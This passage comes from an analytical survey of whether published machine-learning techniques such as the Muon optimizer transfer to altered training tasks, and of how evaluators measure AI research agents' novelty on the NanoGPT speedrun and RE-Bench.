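Learning-rate schedules can produce the same illusion. Models usually reach their best loss only when the learning rate has fallen almost to zero. Suppose an ordinary method and a new one are both scheduled for 100,000 steps and reach the same final loss, the ordinary one in ten hours and the new one in eight. After eight hours, the ordinary method looks worse because its learning rate is still too high. It might have matched the new method if the researcher had scheduled its run for eight hours. Kaddour and colleagues found this flaw in several of the papers they examined.

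A technique can also do worse when the metric changes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, sigmoid attention, which replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each attention score, had a validation loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average test score was 16 percentage points lower. This is a reason to be cautious about ReLU attention, the permitted substitute in METR's division-free task, because its weights don't sum to one either and the published support for it in language models is mostly based on loss. But Softpick's weights don't sum to one either, and it had the highest average test score at 1.2 billion parameters, so the missing constraint can't fully explain sigmoid attention's low score.

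### Muon under changing conditions

Recent papers disagree about how much of Muon's advantage remains in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, published in 2025, tuned AdamW and its alternatives equally carefully. The speedup over AdamW from matrix-based optimizers such as Muon fell from 1.4 for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion, which gives a T of ln 1.1 / ln 1.4 = 0.28. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 for alternatives to AdamW.

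*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a more favourable result from Liu and colleagues, who found Muon about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW for models with several billion parameters. Different tuning of AdamW could explain part of the gap, but nobody seems to have settled this with a shared baseline at that size.

Comparing optimizers at equal training time instead of equal data can reverse their ranking. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image models, with matched initial weights. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language. The standard implementation of Muon took up more than half of the training time in these experiments, whereas the speedrun's large batches and faster code keep the overhead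 under 2%. Whether Muon's advantage transfers therefore depends partly on how efficiently it is implemented.

Muon also needs more careful tuning. When the same researchers picked one setting at random for each optimizer, the expected shortfall on their validation measure was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. An agent with time for only a few experiments may reasonably prefer AdamW, even on a task where a tuned Muon would perform better.

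Moving from pretraining to fine-tuning is another alteration. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports almost identical losses for Muon and AdamW at their best learning rates, so little of Muon's pretraining advantage carried over to fine-tuning, as measured by loss. Muon's loss rose quickly when the learning rate was too high, while AdamW's hardly changed.

The choice of optimizer in pretraining may also affect how well a model performs after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with Muon did better after fine-tuning when pretraining data was limited, but those pretrained with AdamW did better once there was enough of it. In larger models, this reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning disturbs a model's outputs, and the researchers argue that a prediction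 survives best when the right token's score is far above the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. The advantage on this measure also shifted from Muon to AdamW as pretraining data increased.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on either the standard amount of data for their size or eight times as much. The figures below are for models fine-tuned with AdamW.

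| Test | AdamW → Muon pretraining, standard data | AdamW → Muon pretraining, eight times the data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.7 → 17.7 | 27.8 → 30.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4 → 15.9 | 18.3 → 20.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 16.3 → 18.3 | 27.0 → 33.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 23.8 → 22.4 | 27.5 → 29.3 |

Muon's average lead grew from 1.3 points to 3.4 with more data, so there was no sign of a reversal. A reversal may require even more data or depend on the fine-tuning task. An evaluator who fixes the optimizer in one stage of training and scores the model after a different stage can't assume that either ranking will hold.

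### How much published ideas contributed to the speedrun

Most published techniques may fail in a new setting, but the few that work can still account for most of the progress. METR's classification of the 77 speedrun records is the best evidence for this. Logarithms turn its speedups into shares of the total:

| Source of the main idea | Speedup | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
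| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 | 1.90 | 55% |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0 | 1.10 | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 | 0.47 | 14% |
| All records | 31 | 3.43 | 100% |

The three shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Simple imports could save a lot of time. One contestant gained 30% by moving the attention code to FlexAttention, a newly released part of PyTorch. One adapted idea was a pattern of shortcuts between layers from U-Net, an image model. METR also graded how obvious each idea was, and attributed an about 21-fold speedup to the shallow and moderate ones, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

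Invention became more common as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, used a contestant's own idea, compared with 33% of the later ones. Muon brought a speedup of 1.26, and the roughly 19 later inventions together brought about 1.27, or a little over 1% each. Contestants turned to their own ideas after they had used the most valuable published ones, and by then there was less time left to save.

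METR relied on a single analyst, and someone else might draw the line between imported and adapted ideas differently. The records also leave out failed attempts, so a contestant who tried ten published techniques and found one that worked would add only one imported record. The classification therefore doesn't measure the average transfer ratio of published work, and it is compatible with the poor success rates that Narang and Zhao found.

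A low success rate matters less to an agent when experiments are quick to run. If one technique in ten helps and a test takes a few minutes, a well-read agent can try dozens in a day. Knowledge of related work can also help when none of it matches the problem exactly, which is how Hume explains Claude's success on his transposition problem.

### Transfer to larger models

Muon has spread furthest beyond the speedrun where it originated. METR notes its use in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. This adoption shows that several developers considered Muon worthwhile at that size, but not how much it saved them. METR suggests that Muon's benefit may grow with scale, whereas *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports speedups that shrink with scale.

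In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy tested a set of changes together on nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. Its leaderboard ranks scripts by how long they take to match GPT-2's score on a collection of tests. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that an AI agent ran 700 experiments on a small model over two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these cut a larger model's training time by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the small model had a depth of 12 and the larger one a depth of 24.

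Blockchain.News' *Karpathy's Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026) attributes the exact figures, 2.02 hours before and 1.80 after, to a post by Karpathy. In a later Hacker News comment, Karpathy gives 1.8 hours as the starting point for a second round of experiments, which reached 1.65 hours.

These reports don't give the training-time gain on the small model, so T is unknown. Some of the changes repaired oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in attention and a lack of regularisation on some embeddings. Such faults probably hurt models of both sizes, so fixes for them should transfer more easily than changes tuned to one size. According to Mintlify, the project's rules also require record entries to work across model depths. Even the larger model is small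 by commercial standards, and Karpathy acknowledged that the same work would be far more complex in a leading laboratory's code.

In the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun's code. The smear gate, also popular in Parameter Golf, was one of the changes that helped. He didn't say in his comment how much of the drop from 1.8 to 1.65 hours came from the gate.

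## Measuring how much novelty an alteration buys

When an agent fails an altered task, it may lack the necessary idea, or it may have the idea but write bad code or run out of time. When it succeeds, it may have remembered the idea from a paper. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by comparing scores before and after the alteration, giving hints, cutting off internet access, demanding new ideas, and tracing the ideas in winning solutions back to their sources.

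### Scores before and after the alteration

The obvious experiment is to give the same agent the base problem and the altered task, with the same budget, and see how far its normalised score falls. But a new rule can make a task harder for everyone, so the evaluator also needs skilled people to attempt both versions:

excess drop = (agent's base score − agent's altered score) − (people's base score − people's altered score)

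If the agent's score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the people's average falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the excess drop is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This suggests that the agent relied more than the people did on remembered solutions that no longer work. It doesn't show that the task needs a new idea, because the people may have solved it with published methods.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a banned operation or a changed score. METR (2026) came closest in a July study of the NanoGPT speedrun, which changed the starting code. The study began with record 12, a five-minute script from November 2024, and later switched to record 78, an 86-second script from March 2026.

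Agents that started from record 12 could have remembered many later records from their training data. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 about recent speedrun records, both could name the changes behind records 13, 14 and 18. During its run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and it added the one from record 14. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR therefore left these runs out of its main results. When METR asked about records after number 78, no model could describe any, not even Opus 4.8, whose training data ran until May 2026.

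Each agent started from record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and GPU time over five days. After many repeat runs to remove the effect of luck, METR credited Opus 4.8 with a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

These gains are small partly because a later starting script leaves fewer easy improvements, whether or not an agent remembers them. METR estimates that each 1% of speedup cost about $200 of human labour before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. Its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people paid the same amount would achieve equal speedups, accounts for this rising cost. For Opus 4.8, the horizon was $3,300, but this figure depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If each 1% of speedup cost $1,000 of human labour, the horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400.

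An evaluator could compare an agent's expenditure horizon from a record whose successors it has memorized with its horizon from one whose successors were not in its training data. This would control for much of the difference in difficulty, but METR reports horizons only for record 78.

### Giving hints

If an agent fails because it lacks an idea, telling it the idea should help. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested this in 2025 with 19 pairs of consecutive speedrun records. The agent received the older script and tried to match the newer one. Its score was the fraction of speedup recovered, or FSR:

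FSR = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

For example, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that starts from the 31.4-minute script and gets it down to 28.8 minutes has an FSR of

(31.4 − 28.8) / (31.4 − 24.9) = 2.6 / 6.5 = 0.40

FSR is the normalised score with the new record's time as the reference score, so it is negative for a script slower than the old record.

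The hints came as pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a description in ordinary language, or a summary written like a short paper. The researchers tested four models with five search methods, under six hint conditions, three times on each of the 19 tasks, which makes 6,840 runs. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The best results with hints came from OpenAI's o3-mini:

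| Hint | o3-mini's mean FSR, lowest to highest search method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary description | 0.16–0.26 |
| Short paper | 0.12–0.25 |
| Pseudocode | 0.40–0.43 |
| Pseudocode and description | 0.27–0.38 |
| All three | 0.24–0.46 |

Even in the best case, with every hint, the agent missed 54% of the speedup. Most of the shortfall therefore came from difficulty turning a known idea into fast, working code. Pseudocode helped more than the other hints, which fits this explanation because writing pseudocode is already part of the programming.

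The scores with and without a hint are more informative together than either is alone. The numbers below are invented:

| FSR without hint | FSR with hint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | The agent already knew the idea or could find it |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | The agent lacked the idea |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | The agent could not carry out the idea |

A small or negative effect from a hint is poor evidence that an agent already knew the idea, because hints can also make agents perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and broke the script. Record 12 relied on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that may be too recent to appear in the models' training data. When the researchers supplied an article explaining FlexAttention, o3-mini's FSR on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

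The four models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The condition without hints is also much less meaningful for newer models. The tasks include records 13, 14, 18 and 19, and METR's runs from record 12 show that newer models remember the changes behind these, so an agent using such a model already has the hints in memory. Repeating the experiment today would require records newer than the model's training data.

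### Removing internet access

Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a solution, but the model keeps what it learned from papers and programs in training, because that is stored in its weights. A model that learned how an optimizer works can still write it from memory offline.

In a study that Prime Intellect published in August 2026, Kimi K3, working offline, wrote its own version of the SOAP optimizer. Its first attempt gave a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. The agent reproduced the fault on a small artificial problem, changed how the optimizer handled one of its running averages, and got the loss down to 3.57 before giving up on SOAP. Kimi K3 had the idea offline but didn't implement it well enough, whereas agents with access to public code had used SOAP in their best scripts three months earlier.

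The study covered 153 runs with 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track. Each run had eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted over a week. Agents could use the supplied files and data but had no outside connection except to the service running their model. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the most promising one after about a day. The company sells computing power and agent tools, and one of the agent programs it compared was its own Prime Agent.

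The score is the share of the gap that an agent closed between the starting script, at 3,290 steps, and the best human result, at 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

This is the same calculation as the FSR, with steps instead of time. The human result was still a claim awaiting acceptance, so the percentages would change if the organisers rejected it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each combination of model and agent program, including these:

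| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 with Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 with Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
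| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Two runs with the same model and program typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart at that point, which is too small a gap to show which did better. Fable 5's much better final result came from a run three times as long.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5 closed over four fifths of the gap with ideas similar to published ones, so even a very high score on this task does not show that a model invented something. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas, and that the better ones tested them more carefully. Kimi K3 deleted two earlier improvements after a new one made them useless. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and saved 31 steps by retesting an old idea late in its run.

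Differences in training data are the main problem with the ranking. Prime Intellect deliberately included models with different knowledge cutoffs, and the training data of a later model may include more papers and contest entries, which could partly explain that model's lead.

The study also has no matching online runs, so it can't show how much the lack of internet access hurt the agents' results. In Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment, GPT-5.5 used the same Codex program with internet access and reached 2,950 steps, 284 fewer than it managed offline in August. But the May result came after several sessions, advice passed on from Claude Code, and some of the roughly 100 human interventions across the two agents. Before that advice, Codex had only reached 3,296 steps, when the score to beat was 3,500. Most of its later progress could have come from the advice and the extra sessions.

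An online agent may also be less inventive. Prime Intellect suspected that its agents in May had focused too much on other people's entries. It gave a few later agents a tool for searching papers, and had the impression that agents without it were slightly more creative.

### Why NanoGPT-Bench gives a much lower figure

Intology, the company behind the AI research system Locus, also tested Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch on the speedrun without internet access. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *NanoGPT-Bench* (May 2026), the agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their computing time adjusting hyperparameters. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex, but usually avoided implementing them.

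The 9.3% describes agents in general, while Prime Intellect's 81.7% is the best run of the best model. The median entry in Prime Intellect's table closed 24.6% of the gap. The comparison also depends on which models were available. Intology reported in May, before the strongest models in the August table were available for testing. GPT-5.5, which was already in use in May, closed 8.1% of the gap in Prime Intellect's study.

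Intology also allowed less time, about 2.7 days on eight H100s. But Fable 5 had closed 41% of its gap after one day, so the time limit can't explain most of the difference.

The percentages also have different denominators. According to Prime Intellect, Intology measured progress against five months of human work on the speedrun. Prime Intellect measured it against the gap between one tuned script and one claimed record, in a contest where people may change only the optimizer and related settings. Tuning hyperparameters probably recovers more of the human progress in such a narrow contest than in one where people have also redesigned the architecture and written new kernels.

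### Demanding new ideas

An evaluator can also forbid the agent from using known ideas. In one session of its May 2026 experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so that the agents would propose new optimizers instead of recombining ideas from the leaderboard, papers and their own earlier results. Neither agent improved on the baseline, whereas in an ordinary session Claude Code beat the human record by combining public methods.

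This is the most direct evidence that the agents could not invent a useful optimizer, but they may have found good ideas and rejected them. In ordinary sessions, agents often tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, which is too early to judge an optimizer. Prime Intellect gives SOAP as an example of an idea the agents may have dropped too soon in their first session. It later became part of both agents' best scripts. The agents had a reason to return to SOAP because other people's work on it was public, but they would have had no such reason to retry an original idea that failed its first test for the same reason.

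People also fail at this most of the time. One speedrun contributor told METR about trying roughly 30 ideas in three days over Christmas. One of them, a new form of attention, worked and made training 3.1% faster. If each idea has a 1 in 30 chance of working, someone who tries 30 will find nothing with probability

(29/30)³⁰ = 0.36

Prime Intellect didn't test people under the same rule, so its result doesn't show that agents are worse than people at inventing optimizers.

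METR estimated how much more work it takes to invent a technique than to borrow one, but the estimate is weak. METR had a language model estimate the hours behind each speedrun record from its code and discussion. A 1% speedup took an estimated two hours or so with a borrowed technique and eight times as long with an invented one. However, METR's prompt told the model that invented techniques require more exploration, so the estimates partly reflect that assumption. In METR's interviews about six records, ideas from papers and contributors' own ideas gave similar improvements for the time spent.

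The result also depends on how strict the novelty check is. NorMuon normalises Muon's update after the Newton–Schulz iteration, and another variant, MuonEq, normalises before it. A lenient check might count MuonEq as new to someone who knew only NorMuon, while a strict one would reject it as a minor variation. A very strict check would also reject much of what people invented in the speedrun, since those inventions often build on older ideas. An evaluator could calibrate the check by applying it to Muon with only the papers that existed before October 2024. If the check rejects Muon, it is too strict to be useful.

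### Tracing winning ideas

A less restrictive approach is to let agents use whatever they like and afterwards trace where their successful ideas came from. METR did this for the human speedrun, sorting the records by the source of their main idea. With agents, an evaluator can also read the logs.

Prime Intellect used its logs to trace when each of three Muon variants first appeared in something the agent could read, when the agent planned to try it, and when the agent first tested it. About 15 hours into its first session, Claude Code read scripts from the speedrun's other tracks and picked out four techniques to try, including NorMuon. It learned of MuonEq later, from a helper agent that had searched public contest entries. Codex tested MuonEq about 74 hours after NorMuon, though the two ideas are nearly the same. An agent that understood why NorMuon worked might have tried normalising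 before the iteration much sooner.

Tracing an entry to the earlier ones it built on is uncertain even when every entry is public. In its account of Parameter Golf, OpenAI traces one strong entry to two earlier ones and "likely" to a third.

The speedrun's official history credits four main-track records to AI systems, each jointly with a person. In an April analysis, METR (2026) classed all four as borrowed or adapted ideas of shallow or moderate depth. The gains were also small. *Aster* (2026) reports a 1.6% speedup for the Aster system, which refined existing kernels, and lists 1.3% and 0.9% for two of the others.

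Four records are too few to show that AI systems don't invent. METR classed a third of all records since January 2025 as inventions, so four records chosen at random would include none about 20% of the time:

(2/3)⁴ = 0.20

The shared credit also makes it unclear who had the ideas. One contribution hardly fits the categories. The AI system Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Station could not have learned about the bug from a paper, but fixing a bug is not a new technique.

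METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to judge the changes its own agents made. The maintainer would have accepted seven of the ten main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but thought most of what the agents tried had little novelty and was "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the data-loading delay itself by examining the time per step in its training logs, but its remedies, such as reusing memory buffers, are standard.

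Tracing can miss borrowed ideas because a log shows which files an agent opened, but not which ideas came from its training. Opus 4.7 happened to write that it was using known improvements, while GPT-5.5 made similar changes without comment. METR says it is hard to prove that such changes didn't come from memory. Tracing can also label an original idea as borrowed, since two people working on the same short script may well find the same improvement independently. Questioning the model before the run helps, but it may still write code for a technique it didn't name.

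### Did the heavily altered environments hold out longer?

RE-Bench contains both mild alterations, which amount to ordinary engineering such as speeding up a kernel, and severe ones, such as building a language model without division. If severe alterations make a task more novel, agents should have taken longer to succeed at the severely altered tasks.

Stanford AIMS Lab's database gives success rates calculated from METR's run logs:

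| Model | Success rate on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Success here means matching a typical expert. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set the pass mark for each environment at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. METR's own solutions are a higher standard. In the paper that introduced RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues reported that only 24% of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts matched or beat those solutions. Opus 4.6's 97% success rate therefore doesn't mean that it nearly always matched them.

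The overall rates limit how much the environments can have differed. Opus 4.6 failed 2.6% of the time. If METR ran all seven environments equally often and every failure occurred in the same one, the failure rate there would be 7 × 2.6%, or about 18%. Opus 4.6 would still have succeeded 82% of the time in that environment, so it usually succeeded under every alteration, including the ban on division.

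Opus 4.5 failed 38% of the time, equivalent to failing every attempt in 2.6 of the seven environments. Its failures must therefore have been spread over at least three environments, and only one of METR's environments bans mathematical operations. Any extra protection from the ban had disappeared with Opus 4.6.

The jump from 62% to 97% may exaggerate the improvement between the two models. If the pass mark is 0.60, a score of 0.58 fails and one of 0.62 passes, so a small gain can turn many failures into successes. METR also later changed the software that runs its agents, which complicates comparisons with older models. METR (2026) found that o3 scored significantly higher with the old software.

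### Difficulty and novelty

A pass mark based on human scores partly corrects for difficulty, since the people had to follow the altered rules too. Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks, including RE-Bench, on 16 kinds of "messiness", one of which was novelty. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. This comes close to separating novelty from difficulty, but the result combines all 16 factors. Limited resources or surroundings that change during the task, which are also among the 16, could explain the lower scores instead.

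In another experiment, they gave agents programming tasks from METR's private code, which could not have been in the training data. The agents did worse than expected from the time METR's own programmers had needed. But outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The simplest explanation is that neither the agents nor the contractors knew the code. An evaluator who had only the METR programmers' times might have concluded instead that the agents were struggling without memorised solutions.

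Claude Opus 4.5's failure on Anthropic's puzzles could likewise come from a lack of precedents or from the puzzles' difficulty. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart with pairs of tasks that take skilled people equally long, one with many published solutions and one with almost none. If agents do equally well on both, the lack of published solutions doesn't matter much.

Publication dates offer another test, because only models trained after March 2025 could have been trained on the paper about replacing layer normalisation with a clip. Newer models are better at most things, so an evaluator would also need results from an environment where the paper doesn't help, such as the kernel environment. If the paper helped, success should have risen more from older to newer models in the restricted-architecture environment than in the kernel environment.

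Stanford's data covers individual environments as well as models, so someone could try this comparison now, but the result would be imprecise. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. If the true success rate is 50%, eight runs give a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the comparison would have to combine several models from before and after the paper.
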